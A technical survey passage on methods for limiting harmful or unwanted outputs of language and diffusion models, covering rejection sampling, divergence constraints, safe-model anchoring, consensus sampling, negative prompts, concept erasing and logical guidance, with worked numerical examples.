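The method has two stages. The first samples many texts from the base model and finds the weights λ_i at which the reweighted samples have the required rates. This defines the target distribution but gives no way to sample from it directly. The second stage therefore trains a language model to imitate the target. It draws texts from a proposal model, weights each one by the ratio of its target score to its proposal probability, and makes highly weighted texts more likely under the trained model. Whenever the trained model gets closer to the target than the current proposal, it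 becomes the new proposal.

Separating the stages makes failures easier to diagnose. If a trained model is still too harmful, developers can measure how far it is from the explicitly defined target and tell whether the target allowed the harm or training failed to reach the target.

### Why fine-tuning alone can't guarantee zero harm

Because softmax gives every word a nonzero probability, a fine-tuned language model can never exclude a text completely. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) shows a more fundamental difficulty. Unless P = NP, there are efficient language models and efficiently checkable requirements for which no efficient word-by-word model exactly matches the original model's distribution restricted to acceptable texts. To give each word the right probability, such a model would have to determine which beginnings can still lead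 to an acceptable text, and for some requirements this is computationally hard.

Blocking forbidden words as they come up doesn't give the right distribution either. Suppose a model begins half its texts with A and half with B. After A it produces a forbidden word 90% of the time, and after B it never does. Only about 9% of the acceptable texts begin with A. If the sampler blocks the forbidden word and rescales the alternatives, half the texts still begin with A, so the blocked model overuses the beginning that usually leads to the forbidden word.

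GUARD, a method by Kim, Thonet and colleagues, combines training with rejection sampling, which draws outputs until one passes the check. Rejection sampling from the unmodified base model gives exactly the restricted distribution, but it is slow if the base model's outputs rarely pass. GUARD therefore first trains a proposal model to approximate the restricted distribution, then samples from that model and rejects outputs that fail the check.

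Let g be the restricted base model, a′ the proposal and g′ the proposal after rejection. Then

D(g‖a′) = D(g‖g′) − ln(acceptance rate)

Training reduces the left-hand side. On the right, the first term measures how far the accepted outputs are from the ideal distribution, and the second measures how much sampling is wasted on rejections. Neither term can exceed the left-hand side, so a proposal that makes the left-hand side small is both accurate and fast.

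The first experiment required 30-token texts from the language model Gemma-2B to contain the word "amazing". The base model's acceptance rate, the share of its texts that met this requirement, was 0.0023. GUARD raised the rate to 0.416, which reduces the sampling term from 6.1 to 0.9 nats. The second experiment required a version of GPT-2 to end stories with a very positive sentence after a sad opening, and GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306.

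Prompting the model to meet the requirement also raised the acceptance rate without any training, but it distorted the distribution. The texts became less varied, and "amazing" appeared mostly near the beginning. Every accepted text still met the requirement, so checking only for compliance would have missed this loss of quality.

Neither experiment concerned harm, and harmlessness is usually a much easier requirement than those they tested. Plain rejection needs on average 1.67 draws per accepted output if 40% of the base model's outputs are harmful, and 1.01 if 1% are. A trained proposal helps mainly when an adversarial prompt makes most outputs harmful. Rejection also takes many more draws when a requirement applies to a whole batch of images, since the chance that every image passes shrinks exponentially with the batch size, as Zhai and colleagues point out. If the requirement applies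 to each image separately, one can redraw only those that fail.

### Calibrating how often a category appears

Some applications need a category to appear at a particular rate above zero. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) adapts the approach to several kinds of generative model and proposes two training objectives. The "relax" objective adds the squared gap between the actual and required rates to a weighted KL divergence from the base model. The "reward" objective estimates the ideal reweighting from base-model samples, then trains the model towards it.

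In their tests on a simple diffusion model, both versions worked less well for rarer harms. The task was to halve the probability of one cluster, using batches of 100 samples. When the cluster initially made up 1% of the output, both versions reduced the error by 80 to 90%. At 0.1% the reduction was about 50%, and for still rarer clusters it was smaller. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 outputs, about 99% of batches of 100 contain no example of it, so training seldom receives any signal about it. Larger batches would help, but they take more compute.

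Smith and colleagues also calibrated TarFlow, an image generator that generated too many lions when it was supposed to generate varied wild animals. They used a language model to label the pictures. The relax version brought the animals closer to equal proportions, cutting the total variation distance from 0.306 to 0.101. But about 8% of the new pictures showed animals outside the wildlife category, and others blended several animals. These defects come from the training, because the exact solution would only change the proportions of pictures that the base model already generates. The reward version stayed close to the base model and didn't fix the proportions.

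In a third test, the language model Gemma-2-9B wrote children's stories about people in various professions. Only 18% of its stories about lawyers had a female lawyer. One set of added weights, trained on several professions, brought the genders closer to parity. The relax version left less than a third as much imbalance as the method of Khalifa and colleagues, but it moved further from the base model. Of six professions that training had not covered, four improved significantly and two became more imbalanced. A developer who limits the harm rate on one set of prompts therefore can't assume the limit holds on others.

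### Steering a diffusion model with pass or fail labels

A diffusion model can approximate conditioning without any change to its own weights. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, train a small separate network to predict whether a noisy image will become an acceptable one. If h_t(x) is the probability that it will, the score of the restricted distribution is

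∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log h_t(x)

The second term is a correction, known as the Doob h-transform, that steers the sampler towards acceptable images. To learn h, one labels clean images as pass or fail, adds noise to them, and trains the network to predict the labels by minimizing squared error, since the predictor with the smallest error is exactly h. Any program that outputs yes or no can do the labelling, and the sampler never runs it.

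The correction equals ∇h/h, so it tends to be large when h, the probability of an acceptable result, is small. Some earlier methods rescale the correction to the same size for every image. To test the effect of this rescaling, Jaiswal and Farooque made the steps the same size across images while keeping their direction and average size fixed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the share of acceptable images fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points, with similar image quality.

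The method made large differences in three settings:

| Requirement | Base model passes | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually red images, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 95.5% to 99.0% |
| Property filter for small molecules | 54.3% | 96.8% |
| Greyscale images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.2% | 60.0% |

For the red images, rejection took 53 to 55 times as much sampling time per acceptable image as guidance. For the molecules, stronger steering reduced the share of unique results from 98.0% to 83.2%.

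When the aim is to prevent harmful outputs, guidance would often save no time over rejection. A guided step on CIFAR-10 takes about 6% longer than an ordinary one, so if the base model passes more than about 94% of the time, rejection is faster than even perfect guidance, as long as the check itself takes little time. Guidance also doesn't guarantee that every image will pass. With Stable Diffusion, 40% of the images still failed, so a developer who needs every image to pass would have to add a final check.

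### Averages that hide the worst prompts

A harm rate depends on the prompts it covers. A language model that answers 1% of requests harmfully might do so at random, or it might give a harmful answer to every request about one weapon. A limit on the overall rate does not distinguish between these cases.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate requirement for each prompt. The trained model stays close to a helpful but unsafe model while refusing every unsafe prompt with at least a minimum probability. A second set of constraints caps the probability of refusing safe prompts, because a model could satisfy the first set by refusing everything.

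A more flexible option is to let a small share of prompts fail. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) consider how much fine-tuning lowers a model's log-probability of a known safe answer. They prove that a limit on the average loss can still allow large losses on some prompts. For example, an average of 0.1 nats allows 5% of prompts to lose 2 nats each. They therefore limit the fraction of prompts that lose more than a set amount, using a smoother upper bound on that fraction so that gradient methods can optimize it.

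In the hardest tests, 500 of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. A moderation classifier flagged 55% of Qwen-3.5-4B's answers to harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning on one classification task. With the constraint, it flagged 34%, about the same as before fine-tuning.

Limiting how much worse a model can get than its reference model leaves the reference model's existing harm in place. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reference model's answers were flagged 79% of the time and the constrained model's 78%. Before its preliminary safety training, the original model was flagged only 55% of the time. The constraint also applies to the probability of fixed safe answers, which may not reflect how harmful the model's own answers are.

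### What a harm detector can get wrong

Every limit on the harm rate depends on someone defining harm and building a detector for it. This is true even of Problem LU, which needs only a prompt for the unwanted concept, because it uses that prompt as the definition and the generator as the detector.

Detector errors change what the limit achieves. Suppose a detector misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 40% of the base model's outputs are harmful, 62.8% of all outputs pass. Conditioning on a pass brings the detected harm rate to zero, but the true rate is

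0.04/0.628 ≈ 6.4%

If the base model's harm rate is 1%, the true rate after conditioning is about 0.1%.

The exact solution multiplies the probability of every output that passes the detector by the same factor, here 1/0.628 ≈ 1.6, so a harmful output that the detector misses becomes at most 1.6 times as likely. By contrast, a single misleading output can be enough to satisfy a minimum KL divergence requirement.

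In practice, training may deviate from that solution, particularly without a KL term to keep the model close to the base model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports repetitive text in one experiment without this term, and attributes the repetition partly to a quirk of the toxicity classifier.

False alarms cause a different loss. Even a 2% false alarm rate can eliminate a whole subject if the errors all fall on it. For example, if a detector mistakes every surgical diagram for gore, the conditioned model never draws one, and an average measure of image quality might barely change. Jaiswal and Farooque acknowledge that their method inherits the biases of both the base model and the labelled data.

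The measured harm rate also depends on the detector's threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab count an answer as harmful if the classifier gives any category of harm a probability above 0.4. A higher threshold would lower the measured rate for the same answers. To find out how many harmful outputs a 5% limit allows in practice, developers need people to label a random sample of outputs, including those the detector did not flag.

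## Divergence constraints that stay finite, and limits on distance from a safe model

Developers without a reliable harm detector may still have models to compare against. They can keep requiring a minimum divergence but change the reference model or the divergence measure, so that one rare output is no longer enough to satisfy the constraint. Or they can require the trained model to stay close to a model they trust.

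### Mixing the base model into the reference

Developers can keep the reverse KL finite by replacing q_u with a mixture that includes the base model:

M = ηq + (1−η)q_u

Here η is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.1. Since M(x) is at least ηq(x) for every output x, log(p/M) is at most log(p/q) + ln(1/η). Averaging over p's outputs gives

D(p‖M) ≤ D(p‖q) + ln(1/η)

Every model at a finite divergence from q is now also at a finite divergence from the reference M, so Khalafi and colleagues' assumption that p stays within q_u's support is no longer necessary. The base model q is at most ln(1/η) from M, which is 2.3 nats for η = 0.1, so any higher required minimum forces the model to change. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a second bound, which here means that D(q‖M) is at most (1−η) · D(q‖q_u).

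Rare outputs now contribute much less to the divergence. In the earlier example, cooking recipes made up 1% of the base model's output and contributed about 5 nats to D(q‖q_u). With η = 0.1, they contribute at most 0.01 · ln 10 ≈ 0.02 nats to D(q‖M).

The three-output example also improves. With q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and q_u = (0.10, 0.90, 0) for safe, harmful and junk outputs, the base model met every limit without changing. At η = 0.1 the mixture is (0.14, 0.85, 0.01), and

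D(q‖M) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.14) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.85) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.57

A 1-nat limit therefore binds again. How much it achieves depends on η:

| η | D(q‖M) in nats | Safe | Harmful | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.17 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 71% | 2% | 27% |

If η is below about 0.005, the base model meets the limit unchanged. If η is close to 1, the mixture is nearly the base model, and the constraint mostly pushes p away from the behaviour it should keep. Developers therefore have to choose η as well as the limit, and a limit in nats means little unless η is also stated.

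The probability of junk still rises more than that of safe output (64% compared with 18% at η = 0.1), because the solution gives more weight to outputs with a high ratio of q to M. That ratio can't exceed 1/η, and it reaches this maximum for any output that q_u never produces. Here, junk is the only such output, since q_u sometimes produces safe outputs.

A q_u that produces only harmful outputs is the best kind to use in a mixture, even though it made the original constraint useless. Safe outputs and junk then both have the maximum ratio, so the preference for junk disappears. With η = 0.1, a 2-nat limit gives about 71% safe output, 14.5% harmful output and 14% junk, so safe outputs remain five times as common as junk.

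For language models, the mixture has to be over whole texts, which is equivalent to choosing one model at random at the start and having it write everything. Mixing the two models' next-word probabilities at every step is easier, but *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* notes that the bound then applies separately at each position. Over 200 tokens (words or parts of words), the ceiling on the base model's divergence rises from 2.3 nats to 460, so rare outputs can again be enough to satisfy the constraint.

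In diffusion models, the mixture's score is a weighted average of the two models' scores, but the weights depend on how likely each noisy image is under each model, and the score networks don't provide those likelihoods directly.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation

Another option is a measure that has a maximum. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with their equal mixture m = (p + q_u)/2:

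JS(p, q_u) = ½ · D(p‖m) + ½ · D(q_u‖m)

m is at least half of each model everywhere, so each term is at most ½ · ln 2 and the total is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Total variation distance is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1.

Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence stay small when a model differs from q_u only by occasionally producing a strange output. If a model copies q_u 99% of the time and otherwise produces something q_u never does, its reverse KL from q_u is infinite, but its total variation distance is only 0.01 and its Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0035 nats.

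But a model can score highly on both without being any less harmful. One example is the earlier model that always draws the same one of q_u's 1,000 harmful images. It gives the other 999 images zero probability, while q_u gives them a total of 0.999, so the total variation distance between the two models is 0.999. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.689 nats, over 99% of the maximum.

In image models, even invisible differences push these measures close to their maximum. The two models from the earlier example, whose noisy pictures differed only by a tiny brightening, have a total variation distance of about 0.99999. A constraint on either measure would therefore count a barely altered copy of the undesirable model as almost completely different from it.

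*The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) shows that a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence is a weighted sum of KL divergences from mixtures, and that it is an f-divergence. Total variation is also an f-divergence. The data-processing inequality holds for every f-divergence, so a lower limit on any of them has the same weakness as a lower limit on KL.

Minimizing D(p‖q) can still give a good solution. A lower limit δ on total variation requires some set of outputs to be at least δ more probable under p than under q_u, and the solution uses the set that requires the smallest change from q. In the three-output example with q_u = (0.10, 0.90, 0) and a limit of 0.7, this is the set of harmless outputs. The solution is about (0.67, 0.20, 0.13), the same as under a direct 20% limit on the harm rate.

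A slightly stricter limit can change the result completely. The undesirable model, q_u, produces harmless output 10% of the time, so another model's probability of harmless output can be at most 0.9 higher. A limit of 0.95 can be met only by producing junk, which q_u never produces. The solution is then 95% junk, 3% safe output and 2% harmful output.

These measures are more useful when minimised. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to forget facts by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence from a fixed refusal, "No idea", on questions about those facts. On other questions, it reduced the divergence from the original model.

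They chose this measure over KL because it pushes the model less strongly towards refusal at the start of training. If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.001, the size of the gradient is about 2.0 for the KL loss and about 0.007 for the Jensen–Shannon loss. The term that preserves other answers starts with no gradient, because the model hasn't changed yet, so a large initial push towards refusal can do damage that later training doesn't repair.

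In a test on 100 questions about lesser-known historical facts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at first answered 76% correctly in at least one of several phrasings. Training with either loss brought this close to zero, but the Jensen–Shannon loss preserved more of the model's general quality. A judge preferred the Jensen–Shannon model's responses to the original model's 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the KL model, where 50% means equal quality. After further training on unrelated data, the KL model again answered 40% of the questions, while the Jensen–Shannon model answered 3%. The later *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) keeps the same approach and also trains the model to refuse when an answer has already begun. Both methods specify what the model should produce instead of the original answers, so they don't reward irrelevant differences from those answers.

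### Staying close to a safe model

An upper limit on the divergence from a safe model does cap the harm rate. If h is the harm rate of p and h_s that of the safe model, the data-processing inequality gives

d(h‖h_s) ≤ D(p‖safe)

where d is the divergence between the two harm rates alone. Suppose the safe model is harmful 0.1% of the time and developers require D(p‖safe) ≤ 0.1 nats. Then h can be at most about 3.7%, since

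0.037 · ln(0.037/0.001) + 0.963 · ln(0.963/0.999) ≈ 0.098

This cap holds for every model that meets the limit, however it was trained. The cap is still 37 times the safe model's harm rate, because KL is an average and allows rare outputs to become much more common. A limit of 1 nat permits a harm rate of 22%, and a limit of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats permits any harm rate.

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) obtain a tighter guarantee by limiting the largest log-ratio over all outputs instead of the average. If no output is more than 2^k times as likely under p as under the safe model, then neither is any set of outputs. A limit of 0.1 nats on this measure therefore keeps the harm rate below 0.111%. They prove a similar bound for ordinary KL, but only if the log-ratio is rarely far from its average, and they add the probability of such large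 deviations to the bound.

The cost is that p inherits the safe model's weaknesses. Suppose the only trustworthy model is (0.299, 0.001, 0.70), rarely harmful but mostly junk. The table shows the model closest to the base model q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) at each limit, with the highest harm rate that the limit allows:

| Limit on D(p‖safe) in nats | Safe | Harmful | Junk | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
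| 0 | 30% | 0.1% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 1.1% | 50% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 3% | 39% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 21% | 22% |

The inequality that caps the harm rate also implies that, at a limit of 0.1 nats, at least about 48% of any acceptable model's output must be junk. If the safe model never produces some useful kind of output, p can't produce it either under any finite limit.

A safe model also has to exist. Vyas and colleagues wanted to prevent copying, so for each copyrighted work they could use a model trained without it. One way to get such models is to split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. Violence and dangerous advice can't be separated out of the data this way. Even for copyright, the guarantee is only relative to the safe model. If a user pastes a text into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model copies it,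 so the limit permits p to copy it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable because a word processor would do the same.

### Anchoring a large model to a small clean one

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) applies an upper limit on divergence to existing language models without retraining them. The risky model, Llama 3.1 70B, can reproduce passages from novels. The safe model, TinyComma 1.8B, was trained only on openly licensed text. The goal is to find the distribution closest to the risky model while keeping its divergence from the safe model to at most K.

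Solving this for whole texts is intractable, so they solve it for each token. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

p ∝ safe^(λ/(1+λ)) · risky^(1/(1+λ))

Neither exponent is ever negative, unlike in the formula for staying away from q_u, so the solution exists for every multiplier λ ≥ 0.

The divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so K works as a budget. Whatever the method doesn't use on predictable tokens is available for later ones. The method also starts with a smaller budget if the risky model assigns some words of the prompt a far higher probability than the safe model does, which suggests that the risky model has memorised the source.

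He and colleagues tested continuations of 16 copyrighted novels and measured how much of the gap in copying between the two models each method closed. Among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap, their method kept the most quality. With this pair of models, sources supported 53% of the claims in the biographies it generated, compared with 9% for the safe model alone and 44% for the best competing method. Its fluency was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the safe model. The combined system ran about 1.1 times slower than the large model.

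These gains required large budgets. The tests allowed between 0.1 and 20 nats per token on average, or 20 to 4,000 nats for a text of 200 tokens. If the safe model were harmful once in 1,000 texts, even a budget of 20 nats would put no limit on how often the constrained model could be harmful. A budget of that size can still limit copying, because a clean model is extremely unlikely to produce a long passage by chance. If its probability of doing so is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, a budget of 20 nats limits the probability of copying to about 4%, and a budget of 500 nats or more gives no protection. He et al. also warn that the guarantee means little unless the safe model is free of copyrighted text.

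### When nobody knows which model is safe

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm for sampling from a group of models when only s of them are assumed to be safe and it is not known which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it and computes the output's probability under every model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it declines to answer.

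The harm rate of consensus sampling is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models. Suppose two models are harmful 0.1% of the time and a third is always harmful. Choosing among them at random gives a harm rate of 33%, while consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 gives at most 1%.

The algorithm is useful only if the safe models often agree. If each round has a 50% chance of accepting an output, all ten rounds fail 0.1% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, they all fail 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues as evidence that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

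### Several references, and whether one can be negative

Theory for training with several reference models also covers only references that the trained model should stay close to. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) maximises a reward minus a weighted sum of divergences from the references, with positive weights that sum to one. As in the earlier work on combining diffusion models, reverse KL merges the references into a geometric mean and forward KL merges them into a mixture.

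For the base model and the mostly-junk safe model above, an equally weighted geometric mean has a harm rate of 3%, while an equally weighted mixture has a harm rate of 20%. A very low probability under the safe model is enough to make an output unlikely under the geometric mean, but not under the mixture.

One could try to make this method avoid q_u by giving q_u a negative weight. Weights of 1/(1−λ) on q and −λ/(1−λ) on q_u still sum to one, and the algebra then yields the reverse KL unlearning solution. But the normalising constant is infinite if q_u never produces an output that q can produce. The paper's guarantees also rely on bounds on how much more likely an output can be under the trained model than under each reference, and those bounds don't carry over to negative weights.

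De Santi and colleagues offer a wider set of operations for merging image or molecule generators. Intersection corresponds to the geometric mean, union corresponds to the mixture, and interpolation finds a distribution between the originals. Developers can chain these operations, for example by intersecting two pairs of models and then taking the union of the results. The method performs each operation through rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, with a new reward calculated for each round. In one test, it intersected two generators of drug-like molecules with average energies of −14.8 and −8.1 hartrees, and the merged model averaged −10.95.

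All of these operations use positive weights, so none expresses "not this model". De Santi and colleagues instead suggest intersecting a model with earlier safe ones to obtain a safety guarantee. Their convergence theorem shows that training approaches the intended merged distribution, but it doesn't limit that distribution's harm rate.

Intersecting two fairly safe models can produce a very harmful one. Suppose one model writes harmless recipes 99% of the time, the other writes harmless poems 99% of the time, and both write the same harmful text the remaining 1% of the time. That text is the only output they share, so their intersection always produces it.

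## Subtracting an undesirable model while sampling

Developers can also steer away from an undesirable model without retraining anything, by combining two models' predictions at every step of generation. The usual combination aims at the distribution that Khalafi and colleagues derived as the solution to the reverse KL problem:

p ∝ q · (q/q_u)^w = q^(1+w) / q_u^w

Here w is the guidance weight, equal to λ/(1−λ), where λ is the multiplier. In the constrained problem, the multiplier is zero if the base model is already far enough from q_u. When sampling, someone sets w by hand, and the push away from q_u continues no matter how far the output already is from it.

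Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives a rule for diffusion models:

s = s_q − w · (s_u − s_q)

The normalising constant Z drops out because it doesn't depend on the image, which makes the rule easy to apply. But if Z is infinite, the target distribution doesn't exist, and nothing in the calculation shows this.

### Negative prompts

Image generators handle the word "without" badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu et al., 2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, which almost always adds a moustache when asked for a nineteenth-century gentleman without one. Users therefore type "a mustache" into a separate field, the negative prompt, and the sampler subtracts the corresponding score.

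The technique comes from classifier-free guidance, the standard way of making images follow a prompt. The model computes one score with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler moves further in the direction of the difference. A negative prompt reverses the sign. With a wanted prompt c and an unwanted one c⁻, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, write the rule as

s = s(x given c) − w · ( s(x given c⁻) − s(x) )

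By Bayes' rule, the target density is proportional to q(x given c) / P(c⁻ given x)^w, which gives more weight to images that are less likely to show the unwanted concept.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, used the same idea to give diffusion models the logical operations AND and NOT. They multiplied densities for AND and divided them for NOT, which means adding and subtracting scores. They noticed that negation alone can be ill-defined, since an image that isn't dark might be bright or random noise, so they always combined an unwanted concept with a wanted one.

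Later work adjusted the direction and timing of the subtraction. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023) subtracts only the part of the negative direction that is perpendicular to the positive one, so that the two prompts don't work against each other. *VSF* (2025) summarises findings by Ban and colleagues that a negative prompt acts with a delay, neutralising unwanted content after it has begun to appear. A negative prompt can even produce the content it names if it is applied in the earliest steps, so Ban and colleagues start subtracting later.

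### Concept erasing

Anyone who runs an image generator on their own computer can delete the negative prompt. In 2023, Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced concept erasing, which trains the subtraction into the model's weights. They compute the subtracted score from a frozen copy of the original network, then fine-tune the network until its ordinary output for the unwanted prompt matches that score. The frozen copy supplies the training targets, so the method needs no training images.

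Concept erasing still targets the ratio q^(1+w)/q_u^w, so a perfectly trained network would have the same faults as a negative prompt. Choi and colleagues measured the side effects by removing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and generating images from 1,000 ordinary captions. The FID against the original model's images was 53.4 for concept erasing and 51.7 for a negative prompt, so both changed harmless images by about the same amount.

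*Negation without Confusion* (2026) also reports that existing erasing methods often reduce image quality and how closely images match the prompt. Its method edits the numerical encoding of the prompt instead, and people preferred its images to those from concept erasing.

### Why the ratio has no upper limit

Suppose two images both lack a moustache, but the model assigns the first a 1% chance of showing one and the second a one-in-a-million chance. With w = 1, dividing by these probabilities weights the second image 10,000 times as heavily as the first, although both already satisfy the request. If the second probability is zero, the factor is infinite.

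This is why the three-output example, in which q_u almost never produced junk, gave 97% junk at λ = 0.5 (w = 1).

*Composition of Pretrained Diffusion Models* (Blohm and Garg, 2026) gives the condition for the target to exist when w = 1. The divergence χ²(q‖q_u) must be finite, because the sum or integral of q²/q_u equals 1 + χ²(q‖q_u). If the reverse KL D(q‖q_u) is infinite, so is χ²(q‖q_u). A base model that meets every minimum KL divergence without changing therefore has no valid target to sample from.

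Koulischer and colleagues explain the same fault in terms of scores. The score of a bell curve points towards its centre and grows with distance. Reversing it gives a push that is weakest at the unwanted concept and strongest far from it, where no push is needed. Take the earlier pair of bell curves with the same centre, where q_u is half as wide as q. If the centre is zero and the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the subtracted rule at position x gives

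s = −x/4 + 0.75 · w · x

The total score is zero at x = 0. For any w above 1/3, which matches the earlier threshold of λ = 0.25, the score points outward everywhere else.

### Why summed scores can miss their target

Even when the target exists, the sampler may not reach it. The subtraction rule is only an approximation because, like the combined score in the multi-concept experiment, it combines the scores of separately noised models.

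In the bell-curve example with w = 0.25, the target has a standard deviation of 4, which should rise to about 4.5 after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2. Combining the two noised scores instead gives the score of a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so the sampler follows the wrong sequence of distributions as it generates the image.

Du and colleagues found in 2023 that compositions of this kind needed more elaborate samplers. Another remedy generates many images together and gives each a weight that corrects the error, then copies images with high weights and drops those with low ones. For the ratio with w = 1, Blohm and Garg show that an image's log-weight grows with the squared difference between the two models' scores. That squared difference also measures the KL divergence between denoising paths, so the correction copies the images for which the scores differ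 most. More accurate sampling isn't necessarily safer, because the intended distribution favours outputs that q_u almost never produces.

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* that simple addition works when each model differs from a shared background in a separate part of the image. They combined models that each draw one object at a fixed place. With an empty scene as the background, the combination could draw several objects together. When the background model instead drew one object at a random place, the combination failed and often drew no objects. A moustache occupies one small region, so subtracting it comes closer to meeting the condition in the proof than subtracting violence, which can affect the whole picture.

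### A fuzzy-logic calculus

Blohm and Garg keep the ratio but limit its effect. Their operations come from fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. They define "not q_u", relative to the base model, as q²/q_u, which is the familiar ratio with w = 1. The important change is in AND. For two densities a and b, one version is

a AND b = a·b / (a + b)

This is never larger than the smaller of the two. "q and not q_u" therefore never exceeds q, so it always has a finite total. Substituting and simplifying gives

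q AND (not q_u) = q · q/(q + q_u)

The last factor lies between 0 and 1, close to 1 when q_u almost never produces the output and close to 0 when q_u strongly favours it. The result is proportional to q²/M, where M is the equal mixture of q and q_u, so it prevents extreme ratios in the same way as mixing the base model into the reference does.

Blohm and Garg also allow a stronger negation, q · (q/q_u)^w. Using w = 3 in their version brings the harm rate in the first row below to the same 5% as the plain ratio with w = 1:

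| q_u (safe, harmful, junk) | Plain ratio, w = 1 | Fuzzy AND, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.89, 0.01) | 68% safe, 5% harmful, 27% junk | 79% safe, 5% harmful, 16% junk |
| (0.10, 0.8999, 0.0001) | 2% safe, under 1% harmful, 97% junk | 79% safe, 5% harmful, 16% junk |
| (0.10, 0.90, 0) | no valid distribution | 79% safe, 5% harmful, 16% junk |

The fuzzy result hardly depends on how rarely q_u produces junk, and safe outputs stay about five times as common as junk. As w increases further, the method keeps outputs that are more likely under q than under q_u and removes the rest. In this example, it removes only the harmful output, but in general it would also keep any harmful output that q_u rarely produces.

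To apply the rule to images, the sampler tracks each image's density under both models as it removes noise. It combines the scores of q and "not q_u" in an average, weighted towards whichever gives the image the lower density. Far from the unwanted concept, q gives the lower density, so the subtraction fades out.

In a test with simple artificial distributions, 97% of the method's samples satisfied a formula that required exactly one of two conditions to hold, compared with none for ordinary products and mixtures. But only 7% satisfied a formula that required exactly one of ten conditions to hold, which contains many negations.

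On Stable Diffusion v1.4, Blohm and Garg found that their method had no clear advantage over ordinary negative guidance for avoiding concepts. For ten pairs of wanted and unwanted prompts, they used CLIP to measure how much better each image matched the wanted prompt than the unwanted one. The average gap was 7.3 points for ordinary negative guidance and between 6.9 and 7.4 for their method, depending on the weight. The calculus fixes a mathematical fault, but that fault may have mattered little in this test.

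### Guidance that fades when the concept is absent

Koulischer and colleagues replace the target itself. Let π(x) be the probability that image x shows the unwanted concept. Instead of dividing by π, they multiply the base density by 1 − π, which gives the base model conditioned on the concept being absent. Differentiating the logarithm gives

s = s_q − π/(1−π) · (s_u − s_q)

This has the same form as a negative prompt, but the weight now depends on the image. The weight is about 0.01 at π = 1%, 1 at 50%, and 9 at 90%. The two images without a moustache receive factors of 0.99 and 0.999999, so sampling no longer favors one of them just because a moustache is even less likely.

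If q_u is the base model conditioned on the concept, Bayes' rule gives π = P(c⁻) · q_u/q. The target is then

q · (1 − π) = q − P(c⁻) · q_u

This is the forward KL solution with the concept's overall frequency as the multiplier, so the rule is likewise exact at every noise level if the scores and probabilities are correct. The equality doesn't hold for an undesirable model unrelated to the base model, since subtracting it could give a negative density.

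The difficult part is estimating π from a noisy image. Koulischer and colleagues update an estimate at each step, raising it if the new image is closer to the prediction made with the unwanted concept than to the one made without it. They tested the method by removing single image classes from models trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. When few forbidden images remained, the method preserved quality and variety better than negative prompts did.

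They also prompted Stable Diffusion for an English breakfast, first with "egg" as the negative prompt and then with an unrelated phrase about a skyline. With the unrelated phrase, ordinary negative prompting still changed the breakfast, while their method left it nearly unchanged. The test used only five prompts, and they did not use an object detector to check whether the eggs were gone.

### LOGDIFF

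*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues, 2026) extends this rule to logical formulas with a method called LOGDIFF. Each part of a formula has a probability and a score. NOT turns the probability π into 1 − π and multiplies the score by −π/(1−π). AND adds scores, and OR averages them with weights that depend on the probabilities. The paper proves that the results are exact when the parts joined by AND are independent given the noisy image, and those joined by OR are independent or mutually exclusive.

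In practice, a classifier trained on noisy images estimates the probabilities. Because π/(1−π) grows rapidly as π approaches 1, Alesiani and colleagues cap the weight at 3, its value at π = 75%. When the classifier is more than 75% confident that the concept is present, the sampler steers away from it less strongly than the theory requires.

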